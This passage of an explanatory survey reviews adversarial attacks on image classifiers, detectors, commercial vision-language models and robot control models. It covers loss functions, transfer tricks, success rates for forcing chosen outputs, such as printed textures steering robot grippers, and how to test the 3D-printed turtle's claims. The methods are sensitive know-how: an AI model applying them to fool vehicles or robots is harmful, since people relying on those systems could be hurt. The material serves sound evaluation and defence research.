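|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, 2025 | GPT-4.5, 95% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 37% | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 78% |
| O-Attack, 2026 | GPT-5.4, 77% | Claude 4.6, 82% | Gemini 3.1, 81% |
| IAU-FOA, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 61% | Claude Opus 5, 76% | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 81% |
| M-Attack-V2, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 60% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 97% | |

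The rows aren't directly comparable, since the pictures and the scoring differ. IAU-FOA, for example, needed a similarity of at least 0.5 and used 1,000 pairs of pictures.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced M-Attack-V2 in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. They noticed that two crops sharing most of their pixels gave almost perpendicular gradients. Most of the encoders divide a picture into a fixed grid of squares, so a small shift changes what falls into every square. Averaging the gradients of ten crops per step instead of using one removes much of this noise, just as drawing more views per step does for a solid object. On the same 100 pairs, the original M-Attack reached 40% on GPT-6 Astra and 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Adding two surrogates of other types raised M-Attack-V2 from 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra.

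O-Attack, by Nie and colleagues, matches features from several late layers of each encoder, not only the last. They reason that models resemble one another more before the final step. They tested this on two public vision-language models as stand-ins for private ones, and in at least one pairing the closest match with a surrogate was between earlier layers. With the same surrogates, O-Attack averaged 77.1% over ten commercial models, compared with 36.2% for M-Attack.

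*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* presents an attack called IAU-FOA. The step that contributed most to its success rate randomly changes overall brightness and the red, green and blue channels. Without this step, mean success on six commercial models fell from 85.5% to 67.5%. Athalye and colleagues used very similar random changes to prepare the turtle for printing. In IAU-FOA, the changes seem to help because a pattern that survives them depends less on one encoder's exact response.

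Extra reasoning has given these models little protection. Zhao and colleagues report 98% attack success on o3, an OpenAI model that reasons about pictures before answering. o3 sometimes detected suspicious artefacts in a picture but still described the target's content.

### How close the answers come

A similarity threshold of 0.3 is lenient, and success rates fall steeply as the threshold rises. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) gives results for a threshold of 0.8. Its own attack succeeded 17.7% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 30.7% on Claude 4.7, compared with 2.1% and 13.2% for M-Attack. At 0.9, M-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.4 was 0.2%.

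Zhao and colleagues also scored answers by keywords that people had assigned to each target picture, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake" for a child with a cake:

| M-Attack-V2, share of pictures | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a quarter of the keywords | 69% | 70% | 99% |
| At least half | 50% | 48% | 88% |
| All of them | 20% | 16% | 48% |

By the turtle's standard for targeted success, an answer would only have to contain the word "rifle", even if it got the rest of the scene wrong. The strict rows' criteria are therefore harder to meet than the turtle's. The loosest row's may be easier, because the matching keyword could be "eating" rather than the object. A tester who cares about one particular word should count the answers that contain it.

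The size of the change also matters. When Li and colleagues lowered the limit on how much each pixel value could change from 16 to 4, M-Attack's success on GPT-4o fell from 95% to 26%. Zhao and colleagues report that at a limit of 4, every attack they tested, including their own, was weak on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

An attacker can also do without a surrogate and learn from the private model's answers. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) blanks out each square of a picture in turn to see which affects the answer most. It then fills the most sensitive squares with noise, tries random variations, and moves towards those that bring the answer closer to a chosen text. This avoids the transfer problem but takes many queries. The method alters a picture file, whereas a printed object would need a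 new print and photograph for every query, unless a simulator could replace both.

### Physical objects and current models

All the results on commercial models above come from edited image files, where the attacker set each pixel of the picture the model received. The random crops and colour changes imitate some of what a camera does, but they don't imitate turning an object, which can hide half of the pattern. Athalye and colleagues found solid objects harder than flat pictures, even with full access to the classifier. The image-file results show that chosen content can transfer to current models, but they don't show how often a printed object would achieve the same.

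A paper with "physical" in its title may still test its attacks only digitally. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) penalised unprintable colours while computing patches against detectors and small vision-language models, but then pasted all the patches in digitally. It also used full access to each model and aimed only to suppress the model's output. *PhysPatch* (2025) proposes a transferable patch for driving systems built on multimodal models, and describes it as physically realisable. But a patch is flat, so it doesn't have to work from every side as the turtle's pattern does.

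The closest test of a fully textured object is a simulation by Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025) in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. They covered a virtual car with a texture meant to disrupt Dolphins, a public driving model that answers questions in words. They optimized the texture to move the painted car's features as far as possible from the original car's, rather than to produce a particular answer. By their measure, the attack succeeded in 78% of tests of Dolphins' driving plans, 56% of its predictions and 28% of its descriptions of the scene. The attack had often failed from a camera angle of 22.5 degrees, so they sampled that angle three times as often as each of the other two.

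Each of the earlier experiments on 3D objects lacks some part of the turtle's task. Zeybey and colleagues counted any error as a success, Liu and Cheung used point clouds, and *Tex3D* counted failed robot tasks. TT3D's result on BLIP comes closest, with a solid object, a chosen label and an answer in free text, but the objects were simulated and BLIP is several years older than current models.

As of late 2026, there appears to be no published test of a printed 3D object designed to get a chosen answer from a current frontier model, and no retest of the turtle on one. The original turtle would probably seldom get its target label from such a model, because its makers computed the texture on Inception-v3 alone and changed the colours directly, much as in the mesh attack that reached its target on other classifiers only 3% of the time. However, the random colour errors they added to account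 for printing favoured larger patches of colour, which may have made the pattern less specific to Inception-v3.

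## Forcing a chosen output from detectors and robots

An attacker targeting a classifier only has to choose a label. A detector outputs a label, a confidence and a box for each object it finds, so the attacker may want a chosen wrong label at the object's location, or no detection at all. A robot's control model outputs movements, so the target may be a single movement, such as "up", or a position for the gripper to reach.

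### One sign, many boxes

Faster R-CNN, the detector targeted in the best-known early attacks, works in two stages. The first proposes boxes that may contain an object, and the second labels each box and adjusts its edges. Several boxes of different sizes usually cover the same object, and the detector discards most of the overlapping ones.

To hide a stop sign from a detector, an attacker has to keep the "stop sign" score below the reporting threshold in every box. Making the detector report a person there instead also requires raising the "person" score above the threshold, and above the score of every other label, in at least one box. As the camera moves, the detector's first stage proposes different boxes, and each shows the pattern at a different size and crop.

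In December 2017, three of the four researchers who raised the stop-sign objection published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They took frames from videos of a camera approaching stop signs and computed one pattern that lowered the average "stop sign" score across the frames. The attack was untargeted, and in the edited videos Faster R-CNN missed the sign or labelled it a kite.

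Small changes fooled the detector on a single picture, but a pattern that worked across views had to be large, and printing weakened it further. Faster R-CNN found the most heavily altered printed sign in 37% of frames, compared with 74% for a real sign nearby. When the results are totalled by distance, it found the altered sign in 16% of frames from far away and 81% from close up, where a car most needs to see the sign. The two less altered designs had little or no effect. The real signs were smaller than the altered ones, which probably makes the attack look weaker than it was. Lu and colleagues suggested that having to predict a bounding box acts as a natural defence.

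Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, forced chosen labels on the same kind of detector. Leaving out a step that keeps the colours within range, their attack solves

$$\min_{x'} \ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\Big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L_i\big(M_t(x, x'),\ y'\big)\Big] + c\,\|x' - x_o\|_2^2$$

Here $M_t(x, x')$ is background $x$ with the altered sign $x'$ pasted in after a random transformation $t$, and $x_o$ is the original sign. $L_i$ is small when box $i$ gets the target label $y'$, and $c$ controls the penalty for visible change. This is EOT with a second average, over the $m$ boxes, inside the first. Discarding boxes has no useful gradient, so at each step the program runs the first stage, treats the remaining boxes as fixed, and computes the gradient through the second stage only.

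Chen and colleagues changed only the red part of the sign. They photographed each printed sign from 15 positions indoors, then filmed it from a car that drove slowly towards it across a parking lot. They counted a detection only if its confidence was at least 30%.

| Target | Indoors, target label | Indoors, any error | Driving, target label | Driving, nothing reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 13 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 47% | 53% |
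| Sports ball | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 36% | 64% |
| None (untargeted) | | 11 of 15 | | 98% |

On the road, the detector recognised the two targeted signs as stop signs in just one of 850 frames, so the attacks almost always hid the sign. But in most frames the detector didn't report the target label either. Distance alone can't explain this, because the detector found an ordinary stop sign beside the altered one every time. Indoors, at distances up to 15 feet, it mostly labelled the "sports ball" sign a cake.

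The choice of targets also makes these results look better than they are. Chen and colleagues picked "person" and "sports ball" because they are fairly similar to a stop sign in size and shape, and noted that the detector can't find a truck that is small in the picture. They also acknowledged that one corner of the "sports ball" sign looks as if it has a ball painted on it, and that the detector labelled this part. A tester therefore needs to check the box's position as well as its label.

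ShapeShifter used flat signs and left 3D-printed objects for future work. Most later textured objects designed to fool detectors have been camouflage, which *SABER* (2025) describes as meant to conceal objects. TT3D's simulated detector test is an exception, but it had no baseline.

### Movements as targets

A vision-language-action model takes a camera picture and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs the robot arm's next movement. It repeats this until the task ends. Each movement is typically seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for opening or closing the gripper. OpenVLA, a public model, picks each number from 256 possible values, so its output amounts to seven labels.

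An attack on a classifier therefore carries over to these robot models almost unchanged, but a wrong label alone no longer means much. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) points out that neighbouring labels stand for action values only about 0.007 apart, too small a difference to affect what the robot does. Researchers usually measure an attack's success by counting failed tasks instead.

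Wang and colleagues used flat patches to push one or more of the seven numbers towards zero, which means no movement. In simulation, the average failure rate rose from 23.5% to between 67.6% and 100%, depending on which numbers they attacked. These rates don't show how often the chosen number stayed near zero, because a robot will usually fail whether it can't move sideways or moves at random. The lowest rate came from attacking a rotation that the tasks may hardly need, so the attack could have held that number at zero without making the robot fail.

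### Textures for a whole task

*Tex3D*, from April 2026, recolours the objects that a robot handles. Even a simple task takes hundreds of frames, and a mistake while grasping matters more than one at the start. The program therefore gives some frames more weight. An image encoder turns each frame $t$ into features $f_t$, from which the program computes how fast the picture is changing and how abruptly that speed changes:

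$$v_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\|f_{t+1} - f_{t-1}\|_2, \qquad \alpha_t = |v_t - v_{t-1}|$$

It rescales both to run from 0 to 1 and gives each frame a weight $w_t$ that grows exponentially with the larger of the two. In one example, a frame during the grasp counted 4.5 times as much as one near the start. With these weights, OpenVLA failed 88.1% of tasks on average, compared with 82.1% when every frame counted equally.

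The untargeted attack makes the robot's movements $a_t$ as different as possible from those it would make with the original object. The targeted attack instead minimises

$$\sum_t w_t \,\|a_t - a_t^{\text{tgt}}\|_2$$

averaged over several camera views, where the prescribed movements $a_t^{\text{tgt}}$ lead the gripper towards an alternative target. These are the simulated failure rates on the spatial tasks of LIBERO, a standard set of robot tests:

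| Model | No attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 15.6% | 95.8% | 96.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3.8% | 78.6% | 80.9% |
| π0 | 3.5% | 74.9% | 75.9% |
| π0.5 | 1.2% | 71.8% | 72.9% |

The texture caused the failures, since random noise on the same objects raised OpenVLA's failure rate only to 24.6%. But the 96.7% figure would also count a robot that knocked the bowl over without going near the alternative target, so it is not a targeted success rate like the turtle's.

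*Tex3D* reports one measure of the chosen behaviour, the average distance between the robot's movements and the prescribed ones. For OpenVLA on the spatial tasks, this distance was small, at 0.0137, or about two of the model's 256 steps if the figure is an average over the seven numbers. However, the main results don't include the same distance for an unaltered object, which might also be small if the two routes are similar. They also don't include the share of runs in which the gripper arrived, which matters because small errors can add up over hundreds of movements.

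The researchers also printed objects and tested them with a real Franka arm. The robot failed in about 67% of trials with their textures and in 41% to 51% with flat patches. This comparison, too, measures only how often the robot failed, not whether it performed an action the attacker chose.

In a real-robot test, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*) placed a printed sphere with a 3 cm radius in view of a two-armed robot. Average success on five tasks fell from 43.2% to 17.6% with one model and from 60.2% to 28.4% with another. The attack was untargeted. The comparison appears to be with no sphere, so some of the drop may come from having any unfamiliar object on the table.

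### Failure without control

Dai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *UniTexture*, measured failure and control separately. They computed one texture for a plate or a bowl that had to work across ten simulated tasks, with upward movement as the target. At each of the $T$ steps in a run, the program asked the model for two movements from the same moment, one with the altered object in the picture and one without. The shift towards the target is

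$$\frac{100}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \big(a_i^{\text{adv}} - a_i^{\text{clean}}\big)$$

where $a_i$ is the upward part of the movement. They also counted the share of steps in which the texture moved the output upward by at least 0.01. On the spatial tasks, the results were:

| Model and object | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, attack | Shift towards target | Steps shifted upward | Same, random noise texture |
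|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, plate | 84% | 53% | 3.0 | 37.6% | 27.4% |
| OpenVLA, bowl | 84% | 25% | −2.4 | 33.3% | 30.3% |
| π0.5, plate | 99% | 33% | 10.6 | 61.0% | 44.0% |
| π0.5, bowl | 99% | 40% | 17.9 | 65.5% | 42.6% |

OpenVLA completed the fewest tasks when the attack used the bowl, but on average the texture pushed the arm slightly down instead of up. This would look like the best targeted attack in the table if failure rate were the only measure. Dai and colleagues attribute the result to OpenVLA's sensitivity to appearance. Even random noise on the bowl cut its success rate to 53%. π0.5 hardly reacted to noise, and its movements did shift in the chosen direction.

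A texture can also steer a robot without causing many failures. On a second set of tasks, the plate texture shifted π0.5's movements upward by 6.6, but the robot still completed 77% of the tasks. When Dai and colleagues chose "down" as the target for π0.5, the shift was only 2.7 and the robot completed 91% of the tasks. They suggest that a downward push often matches what the arm was already about to do.

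In *SteerTrace* (2026), which attacks the picture a robot model receives rather than an object, the comparison attacks likewise caused some failures but almost no steering. Other recent work uses stricter measures. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports the share of steps that match the chosen movement. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which alters the written instruction, counts an attack as successful only if the robot reaches the attacker's target, not if it merely fails its task.

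### Drawing a robot to the wrong object

The clearest evidence that a textured object can produce a chosen behaviour comes from *Beyond the Patch*, published in March 2026. The researchers trained a simulated gripper with a camera on its wrist to reach a can of tomato soup. They then recoloured a mustard bottle so that the gripper would go to the bottle instead. The main part of their loss is

$$1 - \cos\alpha + 0.1\,\|p_{\text{adv}} - p_{\text{next}}\|_2$$

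where $p_{\text{next}}$ is the position the gripper would reach with its next movement, $p_{\text{adv}}$ is the bottle's position, and $\alpha$ is the angle between the direction the gripper would then face and the direction of the bottle. A smaller term draws the model's attention from the can to the bottle.

They reported how often the gripper missed the can and how often it went to the altered object. To compare solid objects with flat patches, they computed a patch for the top of a thin slab under the same conditions. The angles below are measured from a head-on view of the patch.

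| Viewing angle | Patch, gripper goes to it | Patch, gripper misses can | Solid, gripper goes to it | Solid, gripper misses can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 73% | 77% | 78% | 79% |
| 40–50° | 31% | 57% | 60% | 70% |
| 70–90° | 11% | 44% | 34% | 57% |
| Average of all eight ranges | 40% | 61% | 58% | 69% |

The solid object's advantage over the patch grew as the patch turned edge-on, but even the solid object lost more than half its effect at the steepest angles. The gap between the miss rate and the rate of drawing the gripper in also grew. At 70 to 90 degrees, the patch made the gripper miss the can four times as often as it drew the gripper to itself.

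In a separate simulated test, the targeted loss sent the gripper to the bottle in 80.4% of runs and made it miss the can in 81.8%. An untargeted loss, which only tried to change the movements, made it miss the can in 15.2%. Going to the bottle is one way of missing the can, so causing a miss can't be harder than sending the gripper to the bottle. The researchers attribute the untargeted loss's lower rate to the gripper recovering once it is knocked off course and loses sight of the bottle, whereas a gripper heading for the bottle keeps it in view. The search with the untargeted loss may also have worked poorly, because it changed the movements far less than the targeted loss did.

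The chosen behaviour carried over to other networks fairly well. Textures computed on one network sent the gripper to the bottle in 79% of runs on that network and in 57% to 71% on three others. They transferred much better than the mesh attack on classifiers did, but all four networks had learned the same task.

The researchers then printed a cube and a cylinder and tested them with a real Fetch robot in two settings. They counted an arrival when the gripper came within 10 cm.

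| Setting and object | Simulation, goes to it | Real robot, goes to it | Real robot, misses goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, cube | 71.6% | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| A, cylinder | 76.2% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| B, cube | 72.8% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| B, cylinder | 75.4% | 53.3% | 63.3% |

Each real rate comes from 30 trials, so the 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 69%. The real goal was a soup can in setting A and a cube-shaped object in setting B, so the robot might sometimes have gone to a plain cylinder or cube as well. Repeating the trials with unaltered objects of the same shapes would show how much of the effect came from the texture.

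## Testing a claim that an object works from any viewpoint

Testing an object like the turtle also requires an unaltered copy for comparison, and the tester has to decide several things before taking photographs.

No standard procedure exists. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), which used stickers and posters to make classifiers misread road signs, noted the gap at the time. Seven years later, *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) still found that differences in lighting, distance, angle and background made attacks hard to compare. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, propose a protocol for flat patches but say that solid objects need a separate one. The steps below put together the parts of published tests that would suit a turtle:

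1. Write down the target label, the labels that count as correct, the range of directions, distances and lights, and the number of objects and photographs.
2. Print each object twice on the same printer, once with the altered texture and once with the original.
3. Photograph both prints from the same positions in the same light.
4. Crop every photograph by a fixed rule, and count the target label, other wrong labels and correct labels separately.
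5. Report the counts by direction and distance as well as the average.
6. Ask people who haven't seen the object before to name it.

Step 1 guards against choices that make the result look better than it is. A tester who has already seen the photographs could leave out the turtle's underside, stop after a lucky run, or count "revolver" as "rifle".

### The unaltered twin

Testing an unmodified copy of the object shows how often the classifier errs without an attack. In the simulation in "Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples", this baseline was 31% for an untargeted score, which counts any wrong label, and 0.01% for a targeted score, which counts only the attacker's chosen label. The untargeted baseline had a standard deviation of 31 percentage points.

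Researchers correct for the starting error rate in different ways, so the same result can look very different. In the simulation, the attack cut the share of correct labels from 68.8% to 1.1%, leaving a raw error rate of 98.9%. Yuan and Zhang subtract the unaltered object's error rate to get the "attack gain", which here would be 67.7 points. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead reports the share of the original score lost to the attack, which would be 98.4%. Anyone comparing published success rates has to check which formula each one uses.

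The road-sign researchers used a stricter control that works view by view. With $y$ as the true label and $t$ as the target, their success rate is

$$\frac{\text{views where the twin gets } y \text{ and the altered object gets } t}{\text{views where the twin gets } y}$$

Both prints have to follow the same path because the formula drops any view in which the classifier can't recognise the plain object. Such a view provides little evidence about the texture. If many views are dropped, the rate describes only the easy ones, so the tester should report how many remain. The formula would drop no views of the printed turtle and baseball, because the classifier recognised the unaltered versions every time.

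A turntable with marked angles is enough to repeat a viewing path on a desk, and a simulator makes this easier. *Universal Multi-view Black-box Attack against Object Detectors via Layout Optimization* (2024) runs a virtual camera along a rail around the object. Lian and colleagues render 7,200 pictures per attack, with the same weather, places and camera positions every time. Their benchmark covers 23 attacks and 48 detectors, and they report a gap between its results and those in the original papers. They suggest the gap exists because newer detectors are more robust and the benchmark's views are harder. Both explanations are plausible, and readers couldn't have found either problem from the original papers.

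*VIPA* compared methods fairly by projecting each one's pattern in turn at every camera position, but it didn't correct for the baseline error rate without an attack. The researchers took the most common label for the unaltered scene as the true one and counted any other label as an untargeted success, so a view that already had a different label would count in the attack's favour.

It can also help to test an object that is altered but not optimised. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, placed shapes on car roofs to hide the cars from detectors that use laser scans. On the detector PV-RCNN, a plain sphere reduced average precision by 21.5%, compared with 7.0% for a shape optimised by an earlier method. In a driving simulator, the sphere beat every optimised shape on two of the five detectors. Much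 of the effect therefore came from having any object on the roof.

For a turtle, the equivalent control would be a third print with a random pattern as strong as the adversarial one. This control matters more for an untargeted claim than for a targeted one, because a random pattern is unlikely to produce one particular label out of a thousand.

### Cropping, direction and distance

The road-sign researchers cropped each photograph by hand to match the pictures they had used to compute the attack. They also tested two stickered stop signs, each made to fool a different classifier, with semi-random crops that kept most of the sign in the picture. The rate at which the classifiers gave the chosen label fell from 100% to an average of 70% for one sign and from 80% to 60% for the other. A real system does its own cropping, so a tester should crop the photographs of both prints with the same automatic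 rule.

Their published results also show why the average success rate isn't enough. A stop sign with graffiti-like stickers was classified as "Speed Limit 45" in 10 of 15 photographs (67%). A coffee mug with a sticker, tested on Inception-v3, was classified as "cash machine" in 10 of 14 (71%). The averages are close, but the attacks failed at opposite ends of their distance ranges. The attack on the sign worked in only 3 of the 8 photographs taken from 10 feet or closer, and in all 7 from further away. The attack on the mug worked in all 8 photographs taken from up to 20 inches, and in 2 of the 6 from further away. If the attack on the sign fails close up, a car may still stop.

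Yuan and Zhang found larger differences when they fixed printed patches to seven objects, including a laptop and a stop sign, and took about 305 photographs of each. The patches produced their target label in 45% of all photographs. The rate was 0.2% in photographs taken from less than a metre away and at least 45 degrees to the side, but 67% at the same angles from one to three metres. Such a jump is odd for a flat patch, and I would want to see the results for each object before attributing it to distance, because the two groups of photographs may show different objects.

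They also predicted the result for each photograph by rendering the patched scene as a splat model. The overall prediction was 46.0%, close to the measured 45.3%. But from three metres or more, the model predicted 42% for nearly head-on views and 35% for moderately angled ones, while the measured figures were 25% and 20%. Errors in different groups had partly cancelled out, so a simulated average that matches the real one doesn't show that the simulation is accurate for any particular view.

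Reporting a success rate for each direction takes more photographs than reporting one average. If a tester divides about 100 photographs among 12 directions, each direction gets about eight. Even if the true success rate is 82% from every direction, there is a 38% chance that at least one direction will have four or fewer successes in eight photographs. A direction that looks weak therefore needs new photographs before anyone calls it a blind spot.

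### How much 100 photographs can show

The turtle's 82% is an estimate from a sample, and a confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved it. The textbook interval is unreliable for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100%, as Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, confirmed in simulations. The Wilson interval does better. For a measured rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ independent tests, it is

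$$\frac{n\hat{p} + \frac{1}{2}z^2}{n+z^2} \pm \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}) + \tfrac{1}{4}z^2}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For the turtle, with $\hat{p} = 0.82$ and $n = 100$, this gives 0.808 ± 0.075, or about 73% to 88%. The baseball's 59 out of 100 gives about 49% to 68%.

Both intervals are valid only if the photographs were independent random draws from the range of views. Athalye and colleagues took their photographs by hand and don't describe them as random. Someone holding a camera may favour comfortable heights or skip the underside without noticing. Taking more photographs in the same way would narrow the interval but leave that bias in place. Choosing the camera positions at random beforehand would remove it.

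Anglin also gives sample sizes for planning. Measuring a rate near 80% to within 10 percentage points takes about 61 independent tests, and measuring it to within 5 points takes about 245.

### Two hundred frames of one object

A video of an object can provide many frames but far fewer separate results, because neighbouring frames show almost the same view. In the TT3D tests, for example, each 20-second film of a printed object yielded 200 frames. If the camera circled the object once, neighbouring frames were less than two degrees apart. A label that typically lasts for 18 degrees would then fill ten frames in a row, so the 200 frames would contain only about 20 separate results, all from much the same height.

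A claim about the method, rather than about one turtle, faces a tighter limit. Some objects are easier to disguise than others, and more frames of the same object can't show how the next one will do. If a test has $n$ views in all, $m$ of each object, the number of independent tests they are worth is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between results for the same object. It is 0 if objects don't differ and 1 if each object always succeeds or always fails. When $\rho$ is 1, all the results for an object count as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out for groups of related test questions.

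The turtle paper's simulation allows an estimate of $\rho$. Targeted success averaged 83.4% over 200 textures, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points. Testing only 100 views of each texture would produce a little of that variance by chance, about 0.0014. Removing it leaves

$$\rho \approx \frac{0.217^2 - 0.0014}{0.834 \times 0.166} \approx 0.33$$

| Test | Views in all | Worth about |
|---|---|---|
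| 1 object, 200 frames | 200 | 3 independent tests |
| 10 objects, 200 frames each | 2,000 | 30 |
| 20 objects, 10 photographs each | 200 | 50 |

So 200 photographs of 20 objects provide more information about the method than 2,000 frames of 10 objects. The exact figures depend on $\rho$, which may differ for printed objects. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) advises treating the number of independent units as the main sample size, because $\rho$ is rarely known precisely.

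When there are few objects, Anglin recommends reducing the effective number of frames further. For ten objects, this cuts it by a quarter, from 30 to about 22. Suppose ten objects got their target labels in 82% of 2,000 frames. Treating every frame as independent gives an interval of 80% to 84%, while the corrected interval is 62% to 93%. The photographs of the turtle and the baseball cover only two objects, so they provide a good deal of evidence about those two prints but very little about what share of printed objects would work.

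### When a system votes over five views

Lu and colleagues argued that a car could outvote a few bad frames. Whether voting helps depends on how often the attack works. If a system takes five independent views and each gets the target label with probability $p$, the target wins a majority with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

The chance that the target label wins a majority is about 96% for the turtle, which has a targeted rate of 82%, and about 67% for the baseball, which has a rate of 59%. Voting strengthens an attack that works in more than half of views and weakens one that works in fewer. At *VIPA*'s average targeted rate of 32%, the chance of a majority would be 19%. The correct label would win a majority less than 0.01% of the time for the printed turtle and about 0.9% of the time for the printed baseball.

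Real views aren't independent, and this can help or hurt the attacker. Imagine that all the turtle's failures lie in one 65-degree sector, which is 18% of a full circle, and all the baseball's in one of 148 degrees. The chance that the target wins then depends on where the five views come from:

| Five views | Turtle | Baseball |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive frames, nearly identical | 82% | 59% |
| Independent | 96% | 67% |
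| Cameras evenly spaced around the object | 100% | 95% |

Consecutive frames from a moving car nearly always agree, so voting across them adds almost nothing. The classifier would label the turtle a rifle in every frame unless the car approached from the bad sector, in which case it would never do so. Voting helps the attack when five cameras are evenly spaced around the turtle. They are 72 degrees apart, so at most one can fall within the bad sector, and the other four outvote it. A tester who knows how a system collects its views should therefore photograph the object in the same sequence and apply the system's own voting rule, instead of calculating a result from the average.

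### Whether people still recognise it

If people also took the turtle for a rifle, it wouldn't be an adversarial object. Athalye and colleagues say that their limit on colour change kept the objects identifiable, but they report no test with people. A tester could easily run one by showing one group photographs of the altered print and another group the same views of its unaltered twin, then asking both to name the object in their own words. Offering a choice between "turtle" and "rifle" would make the task too easy. The second group's answers would also show which views are hard for people even without the attack.

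A turtle with strange markings can pass the recognition test even if people notice that it looks odd. There is no agreed way to measure whether people notice, according to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*.

### "At every viewpoint"

LabSix's announcement described a turtle "classified at every viewpoint as a 'rifle'" and a baseball that was classified as an espresso "at every angle". A caption in the 2018 paper repeats the phrase about the turtle, although the same paper reports that 18 of the 100 photographs got another label. Taken literally, the claim is false, since a single failure refutes it. Even 100 successes out of 100 would not have proved it, because the Wilson interval for that result has a lower bound of 96%.

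"Every viewpoint" is most fairly read as the range of views the attack was designed for. The optimisation included every rotation of the turtle, and Inception-v3 usually classified the resulting object as a rifle, and hardly ever as a turtle, in photographs from different viewpoints. This reading fits the paper's more careful statements, such as its report that both objects received their target label "in the majority of viewpoints". The paper also prints all 100 photographs of each object, so readers can examine the failures.

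A precise claim would be that Inception-v3 labelled the printed turtle "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs taken by hand from many sides, and labelled a print in the original colours "turtle" every time. For the baseball, the photographs only just support "most angles", because the confidence interval around its 59% success rate begins slightly below half.

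## Defending a classifier

Some defences change the picture before the classifier receives it. Others retrain the classifier, move the camera or rely on the rest of the system to compensate for a mistake. Researchers have mostly tested them against attacks that aim for any wrong label or try to hide an object, so the results only partly show how well they work against attacks that aim for a chosen label. A defence that keeps all errors rare also keeps the chosen error rare, but a defence that allows many errors may still prevent the one the attacker wants.

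How well a defence works also depends on what the attacker knows about it. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs after the defence is complete, knowing how it works. Several defences stop almost every attack made for the undefended model but fail against adaptive ones.

### Random changes to the picture

In 2018, Xie and colleagues proposed making the classifier's input unpredictable. They enlarged each picture to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and placed it at a random position on a blank square 331 pixels wide. This misaligns alterations tuned to exact pixel positions, like the one on the cat that stopped working when Athalye enlarged the picture by 0.2%. Xie and colleagues attacked their own defence by optimising each alteration over a small fixed set of sizes and positions, and Inception-v3 still labelled 32.8% of the pictures correctly. They dismissed an attack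 over many more combinations as computationally impossible.

The 32 widths and the positions they allow give 12,528 combinations, but EOT needs to try only a few random ones at each step. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used EOT this way on ImageNet pictures with randomly chosen target labels. They reached the target for every picture and cut accuracy to zero, changing no pixel value by more than about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The result held even when they counted a picture as a success only if the classifier was wrong in all ten random draws.

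The turtle would probably survive this defence without any redesign. The defence changes the picture's size by at most 10%, and the turtle's makers had already averaged over larger changes than that, as well as over shifts and noise. An attacker who knows about the defence can also add it to the optimisation, by drawing a view $v$ and then one of the defence's random changes $t$:

$$\max_{T'} \ \mathbb{E}_{v,\,t}\big[\log P(y_{\text{adv}} \mid t(r_v(T')))\big]$$

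The defender could make the random changes stronger, but they are applied to ordinary photographs as well. A distortion strong enough to wipe out a pattern of broad patches will often make the turtle hard to recognise too.

Other input defences have no useful gradient. Guo and colleagues tried JPEG compression, fewer colour levels, and two methods that rebuild parts of the picture, and reported accuracy above 60% for the strongest. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran each defence normally but calculated the gradient as if the defence had left the picture unchanged. When a defence was also random, they averaged the gradient over random draws. Against the strongest defence, they again produced the target label every time and cut accuracy to zero. Xu and colleagues later used the same method for their printer and camera, calculating the gradient as if neither changed the picture.

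*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) gives a similar result for Deeplab v2, a model that labels every pixel of a picture. Randomly changing the input seemed to protect the model, but the protection disappeared when the researchers averaged the gradient over ten random changes at each step of the attack.

Of nine defences that one conference accepted in 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven worked by making the gradient missing, wrong or noisy. They broke six of these completely and one partly. They also list signs that a defence has blocked the gradient without making the model more robust:

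- A single large step fools the model more often than many small ones.
- Attacks without access to the model do better than attacks with it.
- Some attacks fail even with no limit on the size of the change.
- Random guessing finds errors that the gradient attack misses.
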